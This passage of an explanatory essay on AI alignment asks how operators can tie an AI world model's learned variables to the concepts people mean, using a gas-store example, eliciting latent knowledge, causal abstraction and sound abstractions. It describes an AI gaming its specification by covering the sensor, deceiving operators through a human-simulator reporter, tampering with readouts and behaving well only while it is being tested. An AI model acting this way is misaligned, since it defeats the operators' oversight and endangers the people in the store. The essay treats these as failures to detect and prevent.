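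*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to find the missing rotation using each latent variable's "footprint", the set of recorded quantities it affects. Suppose temperature affects both the thermometer and the gas meter, while gas affects only the gas meter, giving three links between latent variables and instruments. After a 30-degree rotation, *u* and *v* each affect both instruments, giving four links. DSReg estimates how the recorded quantities respond to small changes in the learned variables, then chooses the rotation with the sparsest links.

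Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact count of links isolates every latent variable, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and certain coincidental cancellations do not occur. One footprint may contain another, as in the example. When they gave two latents the same footprint, the method found the pair but could not separate the two. The proof assumes a normally distributed world, as LeJEPA does. The tests used simulated or rendered data, with no physical robot.

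Ten variables known only "up to order and sign" have 10! possible orders and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, or about 3.7 billion arrangements. But a few confirmed examples of each factor could identify the correct arrangement, just as a single leak shows which value of *z* means "leak".

A specification may not need every factor. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can separate the latents that matter for a task from those that don't, under weaker assumptions about the latents' distribution. Somebody has to supply the tasks, or at least a large pool of candidates. For the gas store, this might exclude the colour of the walls but still leave gas and temperature mixed together, if both matter for preventing leaks.

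These theorems describe the best solution to a training problem, which an actual network may not reach. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of world model on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a simple reaching arm. They had each model predict its future latent state from a list of actions, then compared the prediction with the state the model inferred from what actually happened. Two of the models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even though their latent predictions were poor after a few steps. The third, LeWM, uses the LeJEPA recipe, and its predictions were not good enough to earn the reward. In the cart example, the predictions of all three models trained on images drifted from the true course within 0.6 seconds. The models inferred positions fairly well but velocities less well. Operators who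 used a latent velocity variable to limit a machine's speed would be relying on one of the model's weakest predictions.

### Which factor did people mean?

Suppose the theory works perfectly and the AI isolates a single real factor. The operators still have to find out which one it is. In an ordinary shift with a leak, gas fills the room, reaches the inlet of the sensor and triggers the alarm circuit. Ignoring the one leak in a hundred that the alarm misses, the three always occur together in the store's old records. They come apart only in unusual situations:

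| Situation | Gas in the room | Gas at the sensor's inlet | Alarm circuit triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shift with a leak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary shift without a leak | No | No | No |
| Leak with a bag over the sensor | Yes | No | No |
| Leak with the sensor's wire cut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somebody presses the test button | No | No | Yes |

The variable *z* could stand for any of the three, since records that cover only the first two rows fit all of them equally well. If *z* stands for gas in the room, covering the sensor breaks the 1% limit, because *z* is 1 in 30% of shifts. If *z* stands for gas at the inlet or for the state of the circuit, it is 0 whenever the sensor is covered, so the AI can meet the limit by putting a bag over the sensor. The operators' latent-based specification would then amount to the alarm limit.

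DSReg would not distinguish room gas from inlet gas if the alarm log were the only record that either affected, because their footprints would be identical. The two also rise and fall together, which violates the assumption of independent latents. A second instrument that responds to only one of them, such as scales under the tanks, would help, as would an experiment that varies one without the other.

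A proxy fits the records only because nobody happened to cover the sensor while they were being made, so a single well-documented shift with the sensor covered could reveal it. A rotation, by contrast, leaves every possible observation as likely as before, so no further observation of the same kind can expose it.

People may also care about something that is not one of the world's independent factors. For example, by "dangerous leak" an operator means a certain concentration of gas in an occupied room. Even if a model had separate, perfectly recovered variables for the gas concentration and for the people in the room, the operator would still have to specify how to combine them.

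### Finding diamonds in another model of the world

The difficulty is greater when the AI's model divides the world up differently from the way people do. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, discusses this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. An ontology here is the set of basic things that a model treats the world as containing. The article uses diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

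An AI's designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, if there is something more basic than quarks. Even if they know exactly what a diamond is, they may be unable to find one inside the AI's model. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. AIXI's designers know what a program's final output means, because it is a prediction of what AIXI's webcam will record, but they have no general rule for finding diamonds in the program's inner workings, even if those include a detailed simulation of every atom.

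The designers could try to avoid this by fixing the model's vocabulary in advance. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and allow only models built from indivisible atoms. Each carbon atom appears in the model as an object of type 6, so the AI can count type-6 objects bound to four others. Then the AI observes experiments that reveal protons and neutrons. People would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. The AI can't do this, because its vocabulary has no nuclei. The simplest explanation it can express is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer, rather than the diamonds its designers wanted.

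This example is deliberately strange, since an AI that runs a gas store is unlikely to overturn physics. But according to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise much earlier, as soon as an AI finds a more efficient way to represent something. The store's model might start with one variable for a leak and later replace it with the concentration of gas in each of a million small cubes of air. The new model would otherwise be better, but it would no longer contain the variable that the specification refers to.

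Somebody would then have to say which patterns of concentration count as a leak. Most cases are easy, but the new model also represents cases that nobody had considered, such as the small amount of gas that escapes whenever a customer disconnects a cylinder. Arbital compares this to the question of whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, should count as carbon when the AI makes diamonds. The answer depends on what people wanted the diamonds for, so it can't be derived from physics.

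### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask whether people could get the answer by questioning the model. In their example, an AI controls the machinery of a building called SmartVault, the same diamond vault used in ARC's work on tampering. A predictor generates the video expected from each proposed series of actions, and people judge that video. The AI searches for actions that lead to videos people like, even if those actions interfere with the camera.

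The predictor seems to have the missing information, because it could hardly predict what a doctored camera would show without representing that someone was going to doctor it. So ARC considers attaching a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple situations where they are confident of the answer, then use it in situations they can't judge for themselves.

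To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people each use a network of variables linked by probabilities. The people's network has one variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, describing what is there. At least two kinds of reporter could answer the training questions correctly:

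- The *direct translator* looks through the predictor's variables, finds the diamond, and converts its position into the people's terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

When people judge the training cases correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so training does not favour the translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator. For example, if 20 of 10,000 training answers are wrong, the translator matches 99.8% of the answers, while a perfect simulator matches all of them, including the mistakes. Once the AI starts to use plans that people can't follow, the translator reports that the diamond has been stolen when it has, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

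A variable *z* that the AI learned from the operators' judgments might represent "gas is leaking" or, as in the human simulator, "the operators would think that gas is leaking". If *z* has the second meaning, a specification over *z* would reward the AI for deceiving the operators.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already models the situation. They do not claim that training would produce the simulator, but they argue that nothing in this training method guarantees a translator, and that a reporter's good record on easy questions can't show which of the two it is.

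### Defining a variable by what it does

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1920s. Nobody sees an electron directly, so what makes the word "electron" refer to one thing and not another? Frank Ramsey proposed a way to restate a theory without its unfamiliar terms. Each such term gives way to the claim that *something* exists which behaves as the theory describes. In the gas store, the restated theory might be:

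There is a property *X* that holds in 30% of the shifts with a neglected valve, and the alarm sounds in 99% of the shifts with *X* and in no others.

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, first published in 1970, Lewis (1983) built a theory of meaning on this idea. A new term gets its meaning from its place in the theory, especially from its causal role, meaning what causes the thing it names and what that thing causes. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* separates the terms a theory introduces from all other scientific terms, which people can already use. As *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* summarises the account, the new terms refer to whatever uniquely makes the theory true. On this view, the operators could let the model define *z*, and *z* refers to whatever plays its role in the real store.

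The mathematician Max Newman identified a difficulty in 1928, in a review of Bertrand Russell's claim that people can know only the structure of the external world. The claim that certain things stand in *some* relation with a given structure is almost empty, because it requires only that there are enough things. For example, a spoon, a mountain and a song can form a chain in which the first is related to the second and the second to the third, because anyone can define a relation as the list of pairs "spoon, mountain" and "mountain, song".

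The same construction works for the gas store. In 1,000 shifts with a neglected valve, the alarm sounds in about 297. Suppose we list those 297 shifts plus any three of the silent ones, and define *X* as the property of being on the list. Then *X* holds in 30% of the shifts, the alarm sounds in 99% of the shifts with *X*, and it never sounds in any others. The restated theory is true, and would be true even if there were no gas. There are nearly 58 million ways to choose the three silent shifts, and each gives a property that fits the theory equally well.

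Frigg and Votsis (2011) single out Newman's objection as the most notable one to this kind of structuralism. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists among the common confusions about it the idea that a restated theory tells us only how many things there are. The theory about *X*, for example, also makes a claim about how often the alarm sounds. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) gives a more careful version, in which a restated theory is true exactly when it can fit all the observations and there are the right number of unobserved things. For the operators, then, defining *z* by the structure of the model adds almost nothing beyond the model's success in prediction.

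Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman's objection does not show structural claims to be uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for. He may be right about physics, but the operators need more than structural claims because their specification is useless unless *z* stands for gas in the room.

A more helpful reply restricts what counts as a relation. Lewis's roles are causal, and a list of shifts doesn't cause anything. If *X* must result from the neglected valve and set off the alarm, none of the 58 million lists qualifies. Other philosophers require the properties to be natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. That also counts against *u*, the sum of 87% of the gas level and 50% of the temperature, because we wouldn't expect such a sum in a law of nature. Some alignment researchers have tried to make a related idea, which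 they call "natural latents", mathematically precise.

But gas at the sensor's inlet is as natural as gas in the room, and it too results from the neglected valve and sets off the alarm. So the reply rules out the artificial interpretations but leaves the proxies, which matter most when the AI can interfere with the sensor. A richer role for the variable could distinguish the two, for example by including the fact that only gas in the room makes people dizzy. The model would then have to include people and dizziness, in terms that the operators already understand. The restriction also helps less with harms such as manipulation, because it is doubtful that there is a natural boundary between persuading someone and manipulating them.

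### Does it help if the AI calls the variable "leak"?

An AI that writes its model as a readable program may well name the variable "leak". The name doesn't change the equations, so it can't affect any forecast or proof. It is evidence of what the variable refers to only if the AI would have been less likely to choose that name for a variable that referred to something else.

Suppose the operators consider four interpretations of the variable equally likely: gas in the room, gas at the inlet, the state of the alarm circuit, and temperature. A language model has learned from human writing how people use the word "leak". It might name the variable "leak" 90% of the time under any of the first three interpretations, since all of them fit the records from ordinary shifts, and 2% of the time if the variable tracks temperature. When the operators see the name, the probability of temperature falls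 from 25% to under 1%. The probability of gas in the room rises from 25% to 33%, but so do the probabilities of gas at the inlet and the state of the alarm circuit.

So a label can help rule out a swapped or unrelated variable, but it does little to rule out a proxy. It helps even less if developers prefer models with reassuring names, because an AI trained under that preference might choose the name "leak" whatever the variable tracked. Asking the AI to explain the name doesn't solve this problem, since a human simulator would give the explanation people expect.

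The name gives the operators a claim to test, which a name like *z*17 would not. If the variable stands for a leak, it should be 1 whenever somebody lets gas into the room, whether or not there is a bag over the sensor.

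## Can interventions settle what the added variables mean?

The operators can test the claim by letting gas into the room and watching *z*. In an interventional check like this, somebody deliberately changes something and compares the result with what a proposed meaning predicts. They can also intervene on a variable inside the formal model, or on the internal state of the AI that wrote the model. Each kind of intervention gives evidence about something different.

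### Changing the store, the model or the AI

A technician can open a gas cylinder in the store to test whether *z* follows a real change. This takes time and may be dangerous, but it is the only one of the three tests that involves the real store.

The operators need only a computer to intervene inside the formal model. They override the equation that normally determines *z*, set *z* to 1, and look at the forecast. Suppose the model has settings for a covered sensor and a cut wire. If *z* plays the role of gas in the room, the model will forecast silence under either setting. If *z* plays the role of gas at the sensor's inlet, setting it to 1 puts gas under the cover, so the model will forecast an alarm with the sensor covered but silence with the wire cut. If *z* plays the role of the alarm circuit, the model will forecast an alarm under either setting.

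This shows what *z* does in the equations, at no risk to anyone. It doesn't show that the equations are right, and an AI with no records of covered sensors may have guessed the part about them. It also doesn't show what plays the role of *z* in the real store, which was the difficulty behind Newman's objection.

Researchers can intervene on the AI's internal state by overwriting some of its network's activations and seeing how its output changes. This shows what information the AI uses. For example, they might find that the AI wrote a variable called "leak" using activations that respond only to the alarm circuit. But an AI that clearly represents gas in the room could still be wrong about when gas is present. If the world model is itself a neural network, changing one of its latent coordinates is an intervention on both the model and the network.

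### Three tests in the gas store

The operators' three candidate meanings make different predictions about what *z* should be when a technician releases gas:

| Test | If *z* is gas in the room | If *z* is gas at the inlet | If *z* is the alarm circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release gas with the sensor covered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Release gas with the wire cut | 1 | 1 | 0 |

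The plain release rules out only unrelated variables. The other two tests together distinguish all three meanings. If *z* is 1 with the sensor covered but 0 with the wire cut, none of the three is right.

The operators need to confirm independently that gas entered the room. If the cylinder's valve jams, *z* should be 0 in both of the last two tests, whether it stands for gas in the room or the alarm circuit. Weighing the cylinder before and after each test would reveal the jam, because its weight would not change.

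The model estimates *z* from the available records. If gas has been released but the records show only that the alarm stayed silent, the estimate may be close to 0 even though *z* stands for gas in the room, because the model has no evidence of the release. The table therefore assumes that the model receives a true account of what the technician did.

Even if the results are perfect, *z* could stand for "the operators would think that gas is leaking". The operators know that the technician released gas, so a variable with that meaning would be 1 in all three tests. Ruling it out requires a leak that the operators would miss even with the model's records in front of them. A colleague could arrange this test by secretly connecting either a gas cylinder or an identical cylinder of air. If *z* is right when the operators are wrong, it doesn't stand for their opinion, but it could still stand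 for the opinion of a better-informed observer, such as the colleague.

### What counts as the intended intervention?

Suppose *z* stays at 0 when the technician releases gas with the sensor covered. Someone who believes *z* stands for gas in the room could object that this wasn't a proper release because the cover interfered with the test.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue about two quantities, *A* and *B*. Sofia claims that *A* causes *B*, so forcing *B* to equal 5 should leave *A* unchanged. Omar does something that makes *B* equal 5, and *A* changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* as well. He keeps trying until *A* stays the same, and she takes this as confirmation of her claim.

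Sofia may be right about *A* and *B*, but she accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people interpret actions in this circular way, no experiment can falsify any causal model that fits the ordinary data. They also prove that no interpretation can avoid this circularity and have all of several desirable properties. They discuss five interpretations that allow falsification, but each lacks at least one of these properties.

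For the gas store, the practical lesson is to write down in advance which physical actions will count as releasing gas and what each possible meaning of the added variables predicts. Anyone who objects to the cover then has to do so before the result is known.

### How many interventions recover a latent variable?

The tests above compare a few candidate meanings that people have already thought of. Researchers in causal representation learning want to recover latent variables without starting from candidates, using data from before and after interventions.

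Technicians can use an intervention to distinguish the gas level *g* from the mixture *u* = 0.866*g* + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the temperature, even though they can't do so from ordinary records. If they hold *g* at 1 while *t* varies, *u* varies too, whereas a variable that stood for gas alone would stay constant.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, base a theorem on this idea. They assume that the observations are a polynomial function of the latents, that this function has a limited degree, and that the observations determine the latents. The learner has to explain the observations with a polynomial of the same degree. The proof has two steps:

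1. The learned variables can only be linear mixtures of the true ones, plus constants. Take a single latent and polynomials of degree two. If the learned variable were a quadratic function of the true one, its square would have degree four, which is too high to match the observations.
2. In the data where technicians hold one latent fixed, the learner must keep one of its own variables constant. If that variable contained any of another latent, it would change whenever the other latent did. It therefore contains only the fixed latent, up to a shift and a scale.

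The learner doesn't need to know which latent the technicians fixed or at what value. The latents don't have to be independent, and they can have almost any distribution, including a normal one.

A *do* intervention fixes a latent at one value. It is a special case of a *perfect* intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes but may still let it vary at random. An *imperfect* intervention leaves some of those causes in place. For example, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees in all weather performs a *do* intervention on temperature, while a small heater performs an imperfect one if the room is still colder in winter than in summer.

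Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the polynomial assumption and allow any smooth, invertible function from latents to observations. Their results and those of Ahuja and colleagues require different interventions:

| Result | How the latents produce the observations | Interventions | What remains undetermined |
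|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One *do* intervention on each latent, plus ordinary data | Order, shift and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible function | Many *do* interventions on each latent, plus ordinary data | Order and an invertible rescaling, with recovery only approximate |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Certain imperfect interventions, plus ordinary data | Some latents stay mixed with a few others |
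| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Any smooth, invertible function | One perfect intervention on each latent, plus ordinary data | Order and an invertible rescaling |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of latents | Any smooth, invertible function | Two different perfect interventions on each latent | Order and an invertible rescaling |

Under the last result, a world with ten latents would need twenty perfect interventions. The learner must also know which two datasets come from interventions on the same latent. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) removes that requirement, again with two interventions per latent. Squires and colleagues (2023) studied the simpler case in which all relations are linear. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, imperfect interventions are generally not enough for full recovery even in the linear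 case.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that more interventional data can't remove the remaining ambiguity without some more direct kind of supervision. The ambiguity is manageable in the gas store, though. The technicians know which test involved gas, so they can pick out the variable that responded to it and calibrate its scale with a few releases of known size.

It doesn't always matter if a concept is spread over several learned variables, as when a model represents a leak by gas concentrations in many small cubes of air. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask how far a model can recode its variables before interventions on whole groups of them change their meaning. Recoding within a group is safe if somebody keeps track of which group belongs to which concept, but mixing groups isn't always safe. Suppose a model replaces "leak"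 and "window open" with "exactly one of the two is true" and "window open". To stop a leak in the new model, the operators would have to copy the current value of "window open" into the other variable, instead of just setting "leak" to 0.

### Do the theorems apply to a covered sensor?

All these theorems require interventions that directly change only the variables they target, and real actions often directly change others too. Releasing gas from a cylinder changes both the gas level and the temperature, because the gas cools as it expands. The technicians could warm the room to compensate, but they would need to know that temperature was one of the latents.

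The theorem for any number of latents also assumes that the observations are always the same invertible function of the latents. Covering the sensor breaks this assumption, because the same gas level now produces a different record. The modellers could include the cover as another latent, but then the function would no longer be invertible, since a covered alarm could be silent at any gas level. So the theorem doesn't apply to this case, the one that matters most for tampering, unless another instrument, such as the scales, still responds to the gas.

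The experiments so far are also small. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mainly tested simulated worlds with two latents. Models with the correct causal structure approximately recovered both latents and usually fitted new data better than models with the wrong structure. Zheng and colleagues point out that methods like these need some control over the process that generates the data. The operators of a gas store have a lot of control over temperature and gas, but people who model an economy can control very little of what they model.

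### Swapping parts of the AI's internal state

Researchers have much more control over a neural network, because they can stop it at any point and change any number inside it. Many use this control to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects.

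The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose the operators think that their AI forecasts the alarm in two steps, by working out whether there is gas in the room and then checking whether the sensor is covered. They run the network on two situations:

- In the *base* run, there is no leak and the sensor is uncovered.
- In the *source* run, there is a leak and the sensor is covered.

The AI correctly forecasts silence in both. The operators then repeat the base run, and halfway through they replace the part of the network's state that supposedly represents gas in the room with the same part from the source run. If that part does represent gas in the room, the network should now forecast an alarm, because its state combines a leak with an uncovered sensor. If it represents gas at the inlet or the state of the alarm circuit, the forecast should remain silence, since both were "no"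 in the source run. A source run with a leak and a cut wire would distinguish gas at the inlet from the state of the alarm circuit, as in the tests on the real store.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A high score seems to be good evidence that the network uses the variable, because the test changes the variable and checks the effect on the output.

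But networks rarely represent a concept in one place. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into new variables. They make the swap among the new variables and translate the result back. In *distributed alignment search*, the standard method, the map is linear, so each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. Training adjusts the weights until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

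### An alignment map that can find anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that *any* network can then match *any* algorithm for the task perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer of the network retains all the information about the input.
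- At each layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The activations still contain the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to values that produce the same answer. The structure researchers hoped to find in the network then comes from the map.

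The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. The algorithm contains one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size while they still had random weights and couldn't do the task.

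A perfect score therefore can't show by itself that the AI in the gas store represents leaks. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned map scored poorly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. The operators could similarly train a map on some parts of the store and test it on others.

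### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the same experiments, linear maps scored close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. A linear map may miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly.

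*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews the disagreement. Some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps are already too permissive, while others think they may be needlessly restrictive. Researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, but when the paper appeared, nobody had shown that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer.

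Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a way for a linear map to join two unrelated parts of a network. Imagine that the gas store's AI has a number *r* that is 1 when there is gas in the room and −1 when there isn't, but that nothing in the network uses *r*. Another number, *s*, controls the forecast, and the AI forecasts an alarm whenever *s* is above 0.5. An alignment map can define a new variable

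*w* = (*r* + *s*) / √2

Suppose *s* is 0 in both runs, while *r* is −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Copying *w* from the source to the base increases *w* by √2. The map translates this increase back by adding 1 to both *r* and *s*. Now *s* is 1, so the AI forecasts an alarm. The swap makes the AI appear to forecast alarms from gas in the room, although it ignores the gas.

In a thought experiment, Sutter and colleagues add a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no effect on anything. A map can connect this neuron to the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are". They also found such "parasite features" in ordinary trained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps they trained were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under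 intervention is necessary for a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient.

In the gas store, the operators could look for a parasite by changing *r* alone. If the forecast never changes, the AI isn't using *r*. This test is easy when somebody has already identified *r* and *s*, but much harder in a large network where the only known variable is *w*.

### Tests that nobody can run or trust

Some interventions are too harmful to carry out, such as filling an occupied room with toxic gas to find out what a variable means. The operators could use a harmless gas instead if they have reason to think that *z* responds to both gases the same way. Some harms, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, may have no harmless version that is close enough. A simulation is safe, but it is another model, so it can only show what *z* would do if the simulation were right.

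Some meanings differ only in situations that nobody has tried. Suppose the technicians always open the cylinder on the floor, and the gas is heavy enough to stay low. Their tests can't distinguish "gas in the room" from "gas below head height". The two meanings would differ if an AI vented gas near the ceiling, which it might do if that kept *z* at 0.

The readout of *z* is also vulnerable if the AI runs the program that estimates *z*, because it can then report whatever value the operators expect. If it controls the scales too, it can make them show a matching weight for the cylinder. The operators should keep a frozen copy of the model on a computer that the AI can't reach, and weigh the cylinder on scales that aren't connected to the store's network.

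A frozen copy still won't help if the test looks unusual. Each test involves a technician carrying a cylinder, so a variable that stood for "gas at the inlet, or a technician with a cylinder" would behave like gas in the room throughout the tests. This could happen by accident if the training data included similar tests. An AI that recognised a test could also produce the same pattern deliberately, by behaving well until the technicians left. Unannounced tests help, as they do with sensors, but only if they resemble normal operation closely enough. The CheatBench agents behaved no better when they suspected a test, but other AIs might.

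### From a finite set of tests to every policy

Suppose *z* gives the right answer in 300 randomly chosen situations. If it were wrong in 1% or more of such situations, the chance of 300 correct answers would be less than 5%. The result is good evidence of *z*'s accuracy in situations that arise in the same way as the tests.

A verifier needs more than that, because it uses *z* to judge policies that may create very different situations. If *z* is wrong only when gas escapes near the ceiling, random tests may rarely reveal the error, but a policy that always vents gas there will make *z* wrong in every shift. A search for policies that keep *z* low could well select that policy.

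Researchers who study causal abstraction face the same problem. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that whether an abstraction holds can depend on the environment in which it was learned. It contrasts this with a stricter definition by Beckers and Halpern, which requires an abstraction to hold in every environment in an infinite set. No finite set of tests can establish that without further assumptions.

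A few tests can support a broad claim if the right assumptions hold. Suppose that twenty on–off conditions might affect whether *z* tracks gas in the room, such as whether the sensor is covered, the wire is cut or a window is open. These conditions have over a million combinations. Suppose the operators also know that any error in *z* is caused by the setting of one condition or the settings of two together, and always appears under those settings. Eight well-chosen tests can include every setting of every pair, so if *z* is right in all eight, it is right in all the combinations. The conclusion fails if an error depends on three conditions at once, or if the AI finds a condition that nobody listed.

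The operators can also limit the AI to conditions they have tested. For example, they could fit the store with pipes that can't release gas above head height, so they wouldn't need to know what *z* does when gas escapes near the ceiling. Their tests would then have to support a claim only about the policies that remain possible, but the AI couldn't do any useful work outside those limits.

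## Can the added variables be tied to variables that people wrote?

Alternatively, the operators can keep their own variable "leak" in the specification and add a rule, called a bridge, that relates *z* to it. The verifier works out from the AI's model what will happen to *z*, uses the bridge to translate the result into leaks, and checks the leaks against the 1% limit.

People can write a bridge by hand, prove that one holds between two models, or train one from examples. Each method needs a source for the meaning of "leak", and the bridge can be no better than that source.

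### Defining "leak" in the AI's terms

Suppose the AI's new model divides the room's 1,000 cubic metres of air into a million one-litre cubes and tracks the gas in each. The operators could explicitly define a leak as more than one cubic metre of gas in all the cubes together, which is 0.1% of the room. The verifier then replaces every occurrence of "leak" with this definition. Nobody has to train anything, and a colleague can read the definition and object to it.

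If half a cubic metre of gas collects in a corner of 100 cubic metres where someone is working, the concentration there is 0.5%, five times the dangerous level, but the definition doesn't count this as a leak. If the operators instead counted a leak whenever any single cube exceeded 0.1%, a customer would cause one every time they disconnected a cylinder. The operators will probably settle on a definition that includes how long the gas stays and whether anyone is nearby.

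This works because everyone knows what the cubes are. If the AI's model consisted of fifty learned coordinates that nobody had interpreted, the operators could not state the other half of the definition.

### Proving that a coarse model covers a detailed one

A verifier may be unable to track a million cubes under every possible policy. Engineers would rather give it a coarse model with a few states, but then they need to know that a proof about the coarse model also holds for the detailed one. It does if the coarse model is a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one, which Dalrymple and colleagues ask for at Level 4 of their list of world models.

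Let *f* give the probabilities of the next detailed state, and let *g* do the same for the coarse states. The abstraction relation *a* lists the coarse states that describe each detailed state. The condition is

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

where each side runs from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and *a* translates the result. On the right, *a* translates first and the coarse model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means that the coarse model has to allow for everything the detailed model can do.

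In a small example, the detailed model tracks the litres of gas in the room. Every hour the ventilation removes half of the gas, and a worn valve then adds either 300 or 600 litres, with equal probability. The coarse model has three states: low (up to 400 litres), medium (up to 1,000) and high (above 1,000).

It would be wrong to say that a low room becomes medium with a probability of 50%. That is true of a room with 100 litres, which will have 350 or 650 an hour later. A room with 300 litres is also low, but it will have 450 or 750, so it is certain to become medium. The coarse model can cover both by using ranges:

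| State now | Low in an hour | Medium in an hour | High in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–50% | 50–100% | 0% |
| Medium | 0% | 50–100% | 0–50% |

With this table, a verifier can prove that a room that starts low has at most a 50% chance of reaching the high state within two hours. The true chance is zero, because such a room has at most 800 litres after one hour and at most 1,000 after two. The coarse model doesn't record where in the medium range the room was, so the verifier has to assume the worst case.

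Computer scientists call a model with such ranges an interval Markov decision process. Dalrymple points to these models in the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, where a commenter doubts that any verifier could handle the state space of a realistic world model. Dalrymple expects programs to learn most of the coarse models and concedes that existing methods won't scale well. But he thinks the bounds can be sound even when the detailed model has infinitely many states. If the bounds are too loose to show that a policy is safe, nobody deploys it.

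Soundness doesn't establish that the coarse variable is the one people care about. A coarse model with the states "alarm" and "silence" can be a sound abstraction of the same room. The relation *a* makes "high" mean a dangerous amount of gas, and somebody has to write or audit that relation. The soundness condition also compares two models, so if the detailed model leaves out a second valve, the coarse one can leave it out too and still be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

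### Training the bridge from examples

When nobody can write down the relation, people can train a classifier on labelled examples and use it as the predicate leak(*x*) in the specification's formula, where *x* is the state of the AI's model. This is the most flexible way to link the variables because it can cover uninterpreted coordinates, which no definition can.

A predicate defined by a trained classifier gets its meaning entirely from the labels. If every labelled example comes from a shift with the sensor uncovered, the classifier can score perfectly by using whichever coordinate tracks the alarm circuit. If the labels record what the operators believed, it may become a human simulator, which predicts what people would believe. The logic around the predicate doesn't make it more accurate, although a formula with a proof looks much more trustworthy than a classifier alone.

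Even unlimited labels can be insufficient. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data about human preferences can't determine a unique reward function, even with infinite data, and that the learned function is usually hard to interpret.

Developers can also tie the model's variables to variables that people wrote from the start of training. A *concept bottleneck model* makes its predictions in two stages. In the gas store, a first network would read the records and score three concepts that people had named and labelled: "leak", "valve worn" and "window open". A second network would predict the week's repair bill from those three scores alone. This restriction does not guarantee that the scores mean what their names say.

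Researchers have found that these scores often convey more than their labels describe, a problem known as leakage. A score between 0 and 1 can carry extra information. Suppose the left-hand valve costs more to repair. The first network can learn to output 0.8 for a leak on the left and 0.9 for a leak on the right. Anyone who reads the scores sees a probable leak in both cases, but the second network can use the difference to predict the repair cost. If the operators set a limit on the average score, an AI could get closer to meeting it by letting gas escape on the left rather than the right.

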